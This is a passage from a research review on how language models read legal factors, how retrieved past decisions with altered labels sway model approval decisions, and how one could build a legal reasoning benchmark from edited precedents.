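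GPT-4 agreed with the expert on 80% of the sentences, but a program that always answered "no factor" would agree on about 90%, because about 90% of the sentences contain no factor. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. GPT-4 disagreed with the expert on 20% of the sentences, and only about 10% had a factor to miss or mislabel, so at least half of its disagreements were false alarms.

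The overlap matters most for comparing cases. Two lists of five factors that have four in common have an overlap of 0.67, and GPT-4 scored slightly lower. The students also disagreed with the expert fairly often, so a mismatch with one expert's labels doesn't always mean the case was misread.

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and newer models probably read such opinions better. The baselines are still useful for judging the newer models' scores.

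### How reading errors affect predictions

In a later experiment, reported in *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) changed only the reader. They predicted the outcomes of police-stop cases from their factors and scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

One standard prediction method scored 0.66 with an expert's factor labels, 0.61 with labels from Llama 3, and 0.41 with labels from GPT-4o. All three versions used the same list of factors and the same division into training and test cases, so the difference comes from the labels. But the test set had only about 35 cases, so the gap between the expert and Llama 3 is too small to mean much.

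The main aim was to find factors without an existing list. Models read the courts' analysis in 50 opinions and proposed factors, which either a person or a model then merged and refined. The best prediction score was 0.56 with the person's list and 0.36 with the lists refined by models.

Every refined list, including the person's, wrongly included the officer's training and experience as a factor. Courts mention it constantly in these cases, but it concerns the officer's credibility and is not a fact about the driver. Llama also generated a plausible new factor, the use of disguise, based on a case with boxes wrapped in Christmas paper. Gray and colleagues think it might belong on the list if other courts have also relied on it.

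### How strongly a factor applies

A list of factors also omits differences of degree, which HYPO's dimensions could represent. In 2025 the same team used language models to estimate a factor's magnitude, or how strongly it applies in a case. Their prompts contained a few worked examples, and some also included dictionary definitions. The team then used the magnitudes to construct legal arguments.

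Magnitudes matter for edited cases because some edits change the strength of a factor without changing the list of factors. If "the driver's hands trembled slightly" becomes "the driver shook too hard to hold a license", nervous behavior is present in both versions, but the officer has a better argument in the second. A model that labels only whether the factor is present would label both versions the same way.

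### Looking for factors inside small models

Those studies judged models by their written output. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, by Zhang and Ashley, instead examines the numbers a model computes as it processes text, to see whether they contain information about CATO's 26 factors.

The research required many short passages with known factors. Tencent's Hy3 model wrote passages of two to four sentences, a DeepSeek model labeled them independently, and Claude Haiku 4.5 settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without one. A human check of 220 passages confirmed the models' labels on 217.

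Zhang and Ashley then ran the passages through three small open models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token (word fragment) as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these lists over each passage and looked for the factors in two ways.

The first was a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations. A high sum for the F16 probe, for example, means the passage probably contains F16. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the language model's. About half of the passages were used for training and the rest for testing.

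The second used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active "features". The autoencoder for Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features, of which only 100 are active for any token. Researchers hope that features are easier to interpret than the activations themselves, where a single number can mix several kinds of information. For each factor, Zhang and Ashley selected the feature that best separated training passages with the factor from those without it, and fitted a classifier to that feature alone.

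They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random passage with the factor than to a random passage without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The probes, which used all the activations, reached 0.998 to 1.000 for every factor in every model. Single features reached 0.86 to 1.00. Both ranges use the best of three layers for each factor, while the table shows averages over all 26 factors at each model's middle layer.

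| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| Best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

An AUC well above chance can still mean many errors, because each factor is absent from most passages. The lowest single-feature AUC was 0.861, for F14 (restricted materials used) in Qwen3-1.7B. At that level, about 500 of the roughly 3,800 test passages without F14 would score higher than a typical passage with it.

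A high AUC can also hide confusion between related factors. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was best for both F16 (someone could reverse engineer the information) and F25 (the defendant did reverse engineer it). Only about 3.5% of the passages without F25 were written to express F16, so a classifier for F25 that couldn't distinguish these from passages with F25 could still have an AUC of about 0.98.

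### Concepts or familiar wording?

Zhang and Ashley also trained a classifier that used only the words and pairs of adjacent words in each passage, giving more weight to rarer ones. Its AUC was near-perfect too, so the probes may have detected only that certain words were present. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that their results don't distinguish a factor from the wording that expresses it.

They print four passages with F19 (no security measures) to illustrate how much the passages vary. The industries and products differ, but three of the four passages contain the words "on a shared drive with no access controls". A feature that activated whenever this phrase appeared would look like a feature for F19.

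The other checks don't rule this out. A feature that detects a common phrase would easily beat five random features. The human check showed that the labels were right, but labels can be right even if the wording is repetitive. The word-based program that scored zero on F19 in 2017 had to process entire court opinions and had few training examples. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the generated passages are much easier than real cases.

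A better test would vary the factor and its usual vocabulary separately. The table uses invented sentences about Mason to show how this could work for F6, security measures.

| | Usual vocabulary | Other vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| F6 present | Mason kept the recipe in a password-protected file with strict access controls. | Mason mixed the drink behind a closed door and let nobody watch. |
| F6 absent | Mason's landlord put access controls on the garage. The recipe hung in the dining room. | The recipe hung on a card in the dining room. |

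A tester would train the probe on ordinary passages and then apply it to all four kinds without retraining. A probe that had learned only the vocabulary would fail to detect the closed door and would wrongly classify the landlord's garage as a security measure. One that had learned something closer to the legal concept would classify all four correctly. Zhang and Ashley propose using more varied wording and passages like the one about the landlord, in which someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures.

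Researchers should run the same test on the word-based classifier. If the classifier still does well, the new passages must contain other verbal clues, and a good score from the probe would again be hard to interpret.

Even a probe that passed would show only that the information is available inside the model, which might not use it when deciding a case. Researchers could test this by suppressing the feature for F6 and checking whether the model's answers about security measures change. Zhang and Ashley leave this experiment for future work.

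### Comparing cases without coding the precedents

Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, tried to avoid coding precedents in advance. In their method, the new case is a list of factors but the precedents stay in prose. For each precedent separately, a language model checks whether the new case's factors cover everything in the precedent. If they do, the model identifies which of those factors the precedent contains. An ordinary program then computes the result.

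The program starts from a default outcome. A precedent is relevant only if all of its factors also appear in the new case. A relevant precedent with the opposite outcome overturns the default, unless a relevant precedent with the default outcome has all the same factors and at least one more.

These rules differ from the reason model. Suppose a bank once rejected a credit card application because of a limited credit history, and a new applicant also has a limited history but has a good relationship with the bank. The program rejects the new applicant, while the reason model would leave the case open because the good relationship favors the applicant and was absent from the precedent.

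Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested the method on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, five favoring approval and five favoring rejection. Each of 50 test sets had ten precedents, with mostly random outcomes, and five new cases with six to ten factors. They counted an answer as correct if it matched what the program would conclude from perfectly coded precedents. For comparison, they gave models all the cases in a single prompt.

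The table shows accuracy when the default is rejection. The last column estimates the score from approving everyone, based on how the test sets were generated and assuming both outcomes were equally common.

| Factors in new case | New method, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | New method, GPT-4o | Single prompt, Gemini | Single prompt, GPT-4o | Approving everyone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28% | 24% | 76% | 54% | 26% |
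| 7 | 42% | 42% | 62% | 56% | 45% |
| 8 | 70% | 74% | 34% | 46% | 69% |
| 9 | 88% | 84% | 14% | 36% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 0% | 18% | 97% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that combining language models with symbolic reasoning becomes crucial as the number of factors grows. But the new method scores almost the same as approving everyone would, and Gemini with a single prompt scores close to what rejecting everyone would. The new method's apparent advantage in cases with many factors may therefore come from how often approval or rejection was the correct answer.

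This is because a new case with more factors has more relevant precedents. A case with six factors covers only about 6% of the possible precedents, so the default usually stands. A case with all ten factors covers every precedent, and some precedent almost always overturns the default. The models tended to call irrelevant precedents relevant, which would make the program overturn the default too often. When the default was approval, the new method's scores followed the same pattern less closely. With six factors, it scored 40% with Gemini and 46% with GPT-4o, while always choosing the opposite of the default would score about 26%.

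The experiment gives better evidence about how well models read. The prompt for writing the applications prohibited reusing the factors' words, so "missed or late payments" became "overdue bills". Fungwacharakorn and colleagues kept an application only if a model could recover exactly the intended factors from it. When they later used the same extraction prompt on relevant precedents, offering only the new case's factors as choices, accuracy was about 80%. A model may therefore identify the factors in a passage correctly once, then misread the same passage when deciding the case.

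## Near-copies with altered decisions, November 2026

A model can read every fact correctly and still copy the outcome of a similar precedent. One way to detect this is to keep the precedent's facts and change only its outcome. Yao, Chen and colleagues did this with refund, warranty and claim requests in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026). A business that uses a language model for such requests may show it similar past cases along with the written policy, and some of those past decisions may be wrong.

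### Ten minutes of hot water

One request comes from an Airbnb guest whose hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reported this on the first day, with a video, and did not move out. The host says the tank is small and refills in an hour. Under the paraphrased policy, an advertised amenity that doesn't work justifies a refund, but a minor inconvenience doesn't.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash received this request together with three precedents, each a near-copy of the request with a few facts changed. In one set, the facts call for denial:

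- The shower head sprays slightly to one side.
- The guests used up the hot water by leaving the tap running for an hour.
- The guest reported the problem three weeks after checkout, with no evidence.

In the other set, the facts call for approval:

- The host canceled the day before check-in.
- There was no hot water at all in winter, and the guest left on the second day.
- There was no running water at all, and the guest left the same day.

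| Facts of the precedents | Recorded decisions | Refund approved |
|---|---|---|
| No precedents | – | 3 of 6 runs |
| Call for denial | Deny | 0 of 6 |
| Call for denial | Approve | 6 of 6 |
| Call for denial | Not shown | 6 of 6 |
| Call for approval | Not shown | 0 of 6 |

Changing "deny" to "approve" on the three weaker cases raised DeepSeek's approvals from zero to six out of six. More surprisingly, when there were no decisions to copy (last two rows), DeepSeek granted the refund alongside the weaker cases and refused it alongside the stronger ones.

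### The label effect and the facts contrast

Yao and colleagues call the recorded decision a label, whether or not it is correct, and define two measures in percentage points:

- The label effect is the rise in the approval rate when the same three precedents carry approvals instead of denials, averaged over the two sets of facts.
- The facts contrast is the approval rate next to precedents whose facts call for approval, minus the rate next to precedents whose facts call for denial, with no decisions shown.

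The next table gives DeepSeek's approval rates over 65 requests with six runs each.

| Recorded decisions | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| All approvals | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| All denials | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Switching the denials to approvals raised the approval rate by 33.6 points in one column and 44.6 in the other, an average label effect of 39.1 points. The effect was positive under all nine policies. The facts contrast, from the middle row, was −23.8 points. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the requests.

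In an accurate record, each decision fits the facts of its case. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests placed next to correctly approved cases and 32.1% of those placed next to correctly denied ones. A tester who swapped whole precedents would have seen only this eight-point difference and might have concluded that precedents hardly matter, when two large effects were canceling each other.

The two columns differ, so DeepSeek wasn't simply repeating the recorded decision. Its rates are in the order that a fortiori reasoning would produce if past decisions were binding. A refund for a crooked shower head would require one for only ten minutes of hot water, while a refund for no hot water at all would leave the question open. A simpler explanation is that the facts and the labels affected approval separately. The facts moved approval by 24 points even when there were no past decisions to reason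 from, and adding that shift to a tendency to follow the labels gives the same order.

### Requests, variants and the human check

The nine policies came from Steam, the IRS, Airbnb, eBay, Best Buy, Apple's warranty, AppleCare+, Allianz travel insurance and Southwest. With help from an AI assistant, Yao and colleagues paraphrased each into five or six numbered criteria and wrote 310 requests. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four runs.

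Each request has six "original variants", three on each side, made by changing one to five fields. Many of these depend on a different rule from the one that makes the request difficult. For example, whether a stay was canceled doesn't affect how much hot water is enough. Each request therefore also has six "same-rule variants", which change only the facts relevant to the difficult rule.

Three people who had not helped write the materials judged 40 of the requests and 70 of the original variants from the written policies alone. Their consensus matched the intended answer on all 70 variants, which is good evidence that the edits changed the correct outcome as planned. They did not check the same-rule variants. For 35 of the 40 requests, the policy did not directly decide the answer, so a model that changes its answer to one of these has not necessarily made a mistake. The change is still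 a problem because the answer depends on a record the model was supposed to treat as secondary to the written criteria.

### Seven models

The table shows both measures for all seven models, in percentage points. An asterisk means that the 95% interval includes zero.

| Model | Label effect, original | Label effect, same-rule | Facts contrast, original | Facts contrast, same-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
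| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* | +2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four of the models followed the recorded decisions. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable shift toward them, and Sol shifted slightly away from them with the same-rule variants.

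Labels can affect a model's decisions even when the average effect is near zero, because shifts in opposite directions cancel. Switching the same-rule variants to approvals made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20, though some of these shifts may be random, since each condition had only three runs.

The comparison also favors the Claude and GPT models because they wrote out reasoning before answering and DeepSeek did not. When Yao and colleagues turned on DeepSeek's reasoning in a separate experiment, its label effect fell from 55.1 points to 37.5, which is still larger than most of the other models' effects.

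That experiment used six invented organizations with their own policies. DeepSeek could not have memorized their past decisions in training, so it must have taken them from the prompt.

### Telling the model not to copy

Yao and colleagues tested two instructions for reducing the label effect in DeepSeek. The first warned the model that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria, which lowered the effect from 39.0 points to 21.8. The second told it not to rely on recorded decisions at all, which lowered the effect only to 29.1. The stricter instruction worked less well, though the intervals for the two results overlap considerably.

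*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when models sorted political texts into categories. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, the Mistral-7B model had an F1 score of about 0.77 when the prompt included similar, correctly labeled examples. Reassigning the category names on the examples lowered the score to 0.41, and adding the correct written definitions raised it only to 0.46. Written rules in a prompt therefore don't reliably override examples that contradict them, at least in models of this kind.

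### Near-copies of another request

DeepSeek's label effect might occur because three approvals in the prompt make the model more likely to approve any request, or it might occur only when the precedents closely resemble the request.

Yao and colleagues paired each request with the near-copies written for a different request under the same policy. For example, the hot-water request would appear with variants of another Airbnb complaint. The label effect was 6.3 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 14.0, compared with 39.6 for the request's own near-copies, so most of the effect depends on close resemblance.

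We would expect this result from a program that copies the nearest case, but it doesn't prove superficial copying. The request's own near-copies share both its wording and its relevant facts, so DeepSeek might have responded to either. Rewording the near-copies while keeping their facts the same would help show whether the wording or the facts mattered.

### Earlier evidence of copying from examples

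Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels on examples in a prompt with random ones and found that performance usually dropped by no more than five points. For a while, such findings seemed to show that the labels barely mattered. But the researchers had chosen the examples at random, so few would have closely resembled the question.

In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) chose the most similar examples instead, and random labels did much more damage. When the examples included an exact copy of the question, GPT-J repeated the copy's label 91% of the time if the label was correct and 74% of the time if it was wrong. They called this the copying effect. The 6.3 and 39.6 points in the DeepSeek experiment show the same dependence on similarity in a task with written rules.

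Copying labels from the most similar examples can also be mistaken for skill. Mishra and colleagues compared Mistral with a program that gave each text the most common label among the similar examples retrieved for it. On two of their three tasks, this program achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that the examples gave Mistral.

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses small invented languages to separate copying from rule-following more directly. A prompt might give one ending for "big" and another for "many", and include the word for "big one" but not the word for "big many". A model that applies the rules combines the two endings, while one that copies reuses an ending from the "big one" example. Of 17 openly available models, six mostly preferred the copied answer, eight preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the split, since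 a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters copied and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion applied the rules.

An older result seems to conflict with the finding that the largest Claude and GPT models resist wrong labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) reversed all the labels on examples and found that larger models were more likely to follow the reversed labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models hardly changed their answers. But in that experiment, the examples were the main evidence of what the labels meant, whereas Yao and colleagues gave their models written criteria to apply. Stronger models may be better at following whatever the prompt presents as authoritative, which would explain both results.

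### Wrong decisions in a retrieval store

In practice, a search program would choose the precedents. Yao and colleagues put all 780 variants in a store and used keyword search to retrieve the three closest cases for each request. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three were near-copies of that request.

DeepSeek's label effect rose to 71.0 points. Without the request's own near-copies in the store, the effect was 25.1 points, well above the 6.3 points for randomly assigned near-copies. The search still found the most similar cases available, so the effect seems to weaken gradually as similarity falls.

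Reversing every decision in the store moved DeepSeek's approval rate 24.9 points toward the wrong decisions, or 15.6 points without the request's own near-copies. Reversing decisions probably had less effect than making them unanimous because some retrieved sets were mixed. Two approvals and a denial become two denials and an approval, which is a much smaller change than from three denials to three approvals.

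Neither Opus nor Sol moved detectably toward the reversed decisions. But even when the store's decisions were correct, agreement with the human consensus was 19.7 points lower for Opus and 15.4 points lower for Sol than with no precedents. Reversing those decisions raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points. Checking the recorded decisions would therefore not have fixed the problem for these models, because the facts of the retrieved cases also affected their answers.

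A store in which every decision is wrong is an extreme case. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) tested a more realistic error rate on models that choose from a fixed list of options. Giving 30% of the stored examples plausible wrong labels lowered accuracy by 7.0 points for a model called Jev and by an average of 12.6 points for six others. For Jev, mislabeling examples lowered accuracy more than deleting them did, and wrong labels did the most damage when they all gave the same wrong answer. The three precedents in the main DeepSeek experiment always had identical decisions, so the label effect there may be larger than it would be with mixed decisions.

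Errors can also build up if a system stores its own answers. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that answered questions about patient records and looked up similar past questions. The agent got 16.9% right with a fixed set of 100 records, 13.0% when it stored every answer it gave, and 38.9% when it stored only correct ones.

### Why stronger precedents lead to fewer approvals

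The facts contrast was negative, by about 13 to 41 points, for all six Claude and GPT models with both kinds of variants. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations.

The model may compare the request with the stronger cases and focus on what it lacks. If the other guests had no hot water at all, having only ten minutes of it may look like too small a problem. This resembles distinguishing a precedent, but the model goes too far if it treats the difference as a reason to deny the request, because a request can be weaker than an approved case and still deserve approval.

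The other is contrast bias, in which serious cases make moderate ones look minor. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect when models rated how well documents answered a search query. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same documents lower scores when they followed highly relevant documents than when they followed irrelevant ones. Llama 2 70B did so only in the shortest batches.

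DeepSeek's stated reasons fit both explanations. They described the hot-water problem as a minor inconvenience when it appeared alongside the stronger cases and as a failed amenity when it appeared alongside the weaker ones.

The control with another request's near-copies gives some evidence for contrast bias. Those cases differ from the request in many ways, so it is hard to tell from them what the request specifically lacks. The facts contrast was still −16.7 points. It was −30.3 points with the request's own near-copies, but the interval for the difference reaches zero.

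The same-rule variants suggest the opposite for some models. They differ from the request only in the facts that matter most, so they make it easy to infer what is missing. Opus's facts contrast was −40.5 with the same-rule variants and −19.0 with the original variants, but the original variants had the larger effect for DeepSeek and Haiku. Both explanations may be right, to different degrees in different models.

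Two further experiments could separate them:

- Show serious cases under an unrelated policy, such as laptops that caught fire, before the hot-water request. They reveal nothing about what a rental refund requires, so only contrast bias predicts fewer approvals.
- Give all three stronger cases a detail that no rule mentions, such as a booking made by phone, when the guest in the request booked online. If the model is looking for what the request lacks, approvals should fall further. Contrast bias predicts no change, because the cases are no more serious than before.

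*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tests whether a model's earlier yes-or-no judgments in a conversation affect its next one. Across 12 models, they shifted the next answer toward the earlier verdicts by only about five percentage points. Here too, the facts may have partly offset the effect of the verdicts. Temkit built the histories from clearly good and clearly bad items, so a run of "no" answers would mostly have followed bad items. If bad items also make the next one look better, the verdicts alone may have shifted answers by more than five points.

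### Close calls for DeepSeek

Yao and colleagues wanted requests that could go either way, but four runs were too few to identify them reliably. A request that DeepSeek approves 90% of the time has about a 34% chance of getting a mixed result in four runs. In 34 further runs per request, only 24 of the 65 requests had approval rates between 25% and 75%. The label effect was 35.1 points for those 24 and 41.5 for the other 41, so it was not limited to requests that truly could go either way.

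The selection matters more for the other models because the requests were chosen based on how unsure DeepSeek was about them. Without precedents, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the human consensus in 94.9% of its decisions, so it was probably confident about most of them. Temkit found that earlier verdicts had about twice as much influence on items a model was unsure about, and Bodner found that wrong labels lowered Jev's score by 15.5 points on items it was unsure about but by 5.3 on items it was confident about. Sol might follow recorded decisions more on requests that it finds difficult. A fair comparison would use close calls selected separately for each model.

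Despite Sol's confidence, its agreement with the human consensus fell in every condition that showed the facts of precedents without their decisions.

### Consumer policies and case law

The models in this study had to apply written criteria, and past decisions were not binding. In case law, a precedent can bind a court, so a model that always ignored past decisions would often be wrong. The results for Opus and Sol therefore don't show whether either model would follow a precedent when it should.

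Posner and Saran's war crimes appeal gives some evidence about other models. Newer models almost always upheld the conviction when the precedent supported it, but their decisions varied more when it favored reversal. Posner and Saran's accident case, in which GPT-5 made no errors, involved more settled law than most of the consumer requests and had no near-copies with conflicting outcomes. A closer comparison would reuse the consumer requests and tell the models that past decisions are binding. A large label effect would then be correct wherever the past decisions determined the outcome, and a model that showed no label effect would be failing to follow precedent.

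## How to build a test from factor changes

Tests with factor lists had answers that a program could compute, but they didn't present the facts as stories. Yao and colleagues used realistic requests, but the past decisions in their test were not binding. A fuller test would combine computed answers, facts written as stories, and near-copies that suggest the wrong answer.

Nobody appears to have published such a test. The following procedure is therefore a proposal as a whole, though researchers have tried most of its steps separately:

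1. Choose a small set of precedents and check that they are consistent.
2. Edit the facts of a precedent to create new cases.
3. Compute which side must win each new case.
4. Write all the cases as stories.
5. Have lawyers check that each edit changed only the intended factor.
6. Run each case several times and score the answers in pairs.

### Contrast sets and altered problems

Machine learning researchers have built similar tests for other tasks. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took ten existing test sets and had experts make small edits that usually changed the correct answer. They called an item and its edited versions a contrast set and counted how often a model got everything in a set right.

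On movie reviews, the model's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original items to 84.2% on the edited ones, and it got 77.8% of the sets completely right. On true-or-false questions about pairs of images, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and only 30.1% of the sets were completely right. In three of the four test sets where the researchers also tested people, people did almost as well on the edited items as on the originals, so the edits had not simply made the items harder.

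Most of Gardner and colleagues' edits change the correct answer. A legal test also needs edits that leave the correct answer the same, to catch a model that reverses the outcome whenever any fact changes.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied two kinds of edit to 279 difficult math problems. Simple edits changed the answer but not the method, while hard edits changed a few words so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94% on the originals, 95% after simple edits and 78% after hard ones. Some of the drop came from using the old method where it no longer applied, but the hard versions also required more advanced math. Huang and colleagues attributed about 40% of the 20 o1-mini errors they inspected to memorization. A legal test can keep the two kinds of edit closer in difficulty, since each can consist of one added or deleted fact.

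The choice of items can also exaggerate a drop. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) altered the inputs to computer programs until GPT-5.4 went from a right answer to a wrong one. Because the inputs were selected to make GPT-5.4 fail, its own drop is not informative, but the drop in other models is. *Reveree* (2026) measured the effect of renaming and rewording hacking challenges, scoring each model only on challenges it had already solved. A model that solves a challenge half the time would seem to get worse on a second attempt even if the challenge stayed the same. Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the edits without looking at any model's answers.

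### Two invented precedents

Invented precedents avoid both memorized outcomes and disputes about the court's reason. This pair is enough to show how the procedure works:

| Precedent | Plaintiff's factors | Defendant's factors | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kiln* | F6, F21 | F1 | Plaintiff, because of F6 and F21 |
| *Orchard* | F4, F6, F15, F21 | F1, F10 | Defendant, because of F10 |

In *Kiln*, a pottery studio kept a glaze formula in a safe (F6) and sued a tile company that knew the formula was secret (F21). The studio had revealed the formula to the company in negotiations (F1) but still won. In *Orchard*, a cider maker had the same three factors, plus a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and a unique product (F15). It lost because it had told 40 outsiders how it made the cider (F10).

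*Kiln* ranks F6 and F21 together above F1, and *Orchard* ranks F10 above all four of the cider maker's factors. These rankings don't conflict, so the case base is consistent.

Real case bases often fail this check. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which a plaintiff won one case and then lost another with stronger facts. A third case can then be forced for both sides, so the tester can't write an answer key. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) resolves some conflicts by considering which court made each decision and when. A tester who used this method would have to include the courts and dates in the prompt, and the model would need to know which courts bind which.

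A program should check consistency and compute the labels, because mistakes are easy to make by hand. In a worked example about trade secrets, Liu and colleagues call a new decision incompatible with two precedents. As printed, the decision rests on a factor that appears in neither precedent, that the product can be reverse engineered, so it is actually compatible with them. Their explanation uses a different factor, so this is clearly a misprint. The same misprint in an answer key would label an open case as forced.

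The precedents should also stay fixed throughout the test. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) cites Horty and Bench-Capon's observation that simply following a precedent can change the law. Suppose a court follows *Kiln* in a case where someone could also reverse engineer the glaze (F16). F6 and F21 now outrank F16 too, so some cases that were open become forced. If the tester adds each answered case to the prompt, they may need to recalculate every later label.

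### The edits and their labels

The table shows the main kinds of edit, each applied to the facts of *Kiln*. The result model and the reason model both give the labels shown.

| Edit | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add a factor for the winner | The tile company signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4) | Plaintiff |
| Add a factor for the loser | The studio had emailed the formula to 60 hobbyists (F10) | Defendant |
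| Add a different factor for the loser | A chemist could work out the formula from a finished tile (F16) | Open |
| Remove a factor for the winner | The story no longer mentions the safe (F6) | Open |
| Remove a factor for the loser | The story no longer mentions the disclosure in negotiations (F1) | Plaintiff |
| Substitute a factor that serves the same concern | A nondisclosure agreement (F4) replaces the safe (F6) | Open |
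| Reword without legal change | The story begins with the tile company's defense | Plaintiff |

The hobbyists (F10) lead to a win for the defendant only because *Orchard* covers them. An edit that changes the label therefore needs a second precedent with the opposite winner.

The labels for two more kinds of edit depend on the formal model. One is a change in magnitude. If the studio emailed three hobbyists instead of 60, factor-based models would still require a win for the defendant, but a dimension-based model would allow either side to win.

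The other is to reverse a precedent's winner. Suppose the cider maker won *Orchard* because of F6 and F21. Under the reason model, the studio that emailed 60 hobbyists must now win too. Under the result model, its case is open, because it lacks the cider maker's agreement and unique product. The program has to repeat the consistency check after every reversal, because a reversal can make precedents inconsistent. If the tile company had also won *Kiln*, because of F1, *Kiln* would rank F1 above F6 and F21, while *Orchard* would rank it below them.

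Chen and colleagues list many factors that should not matter in Chinese criminal cases, such as the defendant's wealth, whether the trial was public and the level of the court. The list is a useful source of label-preserving edits, but a tester has to check each factor against the legal system in question. In a common law country, for example, the level of the court can determine whether a precedent binds.

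### Making the closest text the wrong guide

Copying the outcome of the most similar case gives a wrong answer only when the winner in that case differs from the correct winner in the new story. The tester can create this mismatch by editing both precedents so that each story's wording is close to one precedent, but either precedent may determine its outcome.

| Wording close to | *Kiln* settles the outcome | *Orchard* settles the outcome |
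|---|---|---|
| *Kiln* | Add the nondisclosure agreement: plaintiff | Add the 60 hobbyists: defendant |
| *Orchard* | Delete the outsiders: plaintiff | Delete the nondisclosure agreement: defendant |

A program that picks the same winner as the precedent with the most similar text gets the top left and bottom right cases right and the other two wrong. A program that picks the precedent with the fewest differing factors gets the same two wrong. For example, the pottery case with the hobbyists differs from *Kiln* by one factor and from *Orchard* by two, but *Orchard* determines the outcome.

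The design also keeps story length from giving away the answer, because a longer story favors each side once, and so does a shorter one. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem in a test on criminal charges. Some of its cases were shorter because they withheld decisive evidence, so it also included shortened cases that still had enough evidence to support the charge.

A language model could still get all four answers right by the shortcut of choosing the defendant whenever the plaintiff told outsiders. The tester should therefore reverse *Orchard*, as with *Tavern* earlier, and state the court's new reason. Under the reason model, both cases that mention outsiders must then go to the plaintiff, so a language model that relies on the shortcut will get them wrong.

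Research on analogies uses a similar design. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) compares a story with an analogous story told in different words and with a distractor that shares the original's vocabulary. The legal version adds a computed answer and a rule about which precedent binds.

A tester can measure how similar the edited wording is to the original. Huang and colleagues used a standard measure of text similarity to search for the original of each edited math problem among all 279 originals. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right original always comes first, was 0.995 for simple edits and 0.986 for hard ones. The search therefore almost always returned the original, whether or not the original's solution method still worked.

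The same kind of measure can't be used to check whether an edit preserved the law. Baral (2026), in *LEXFLIP*, made 373 small edits to Quebec statutes, such as changing "must" to "may". One popular similarity measure gave the edited sentences an average score of 0.982, where an identical sentence scores 1.000 and an unrelated one averages 0.193. Baral had no lawyers rate the edits, but few would dispute that "must" and "may" differ. Such differences have little effect on similarity scores, which makes the scores useful for comparing wording but useless for comparing legal effect.

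### Turning factor lists into stories

The easiest way to write many stories is to fill in templates. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) does this with puzzles about witnesses. For example, Alice says the train is late, Bob says Alice is lying, and the model has to decide whether to believe that the train is late. A program builds a graph of who accuses whom, computes the answer, and fills in the text from lists of 474 names and 90 statements. The program can generate new puzzles at any time, so a model can't have memorized the answers.

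A test builder still needs to check the mix of correct answers. In the set with more than one line of accusations, always answering "no" would have scored about 91%, though Steging and colleagues also reported measures that correct for this imbalance.

Filled-in templates all read alike, so the tester could have a language model write more varied stories. The tester would give the model the factor list, as Fungwacharakorn and colleagues did for credit card applications, and tell it to include no other relevant facts. It is safer for a person to write the edits. Gardner and colleagues' edits took one to three minutes each for most of their test sets, and a one-sentence change is easier to check than a new story.

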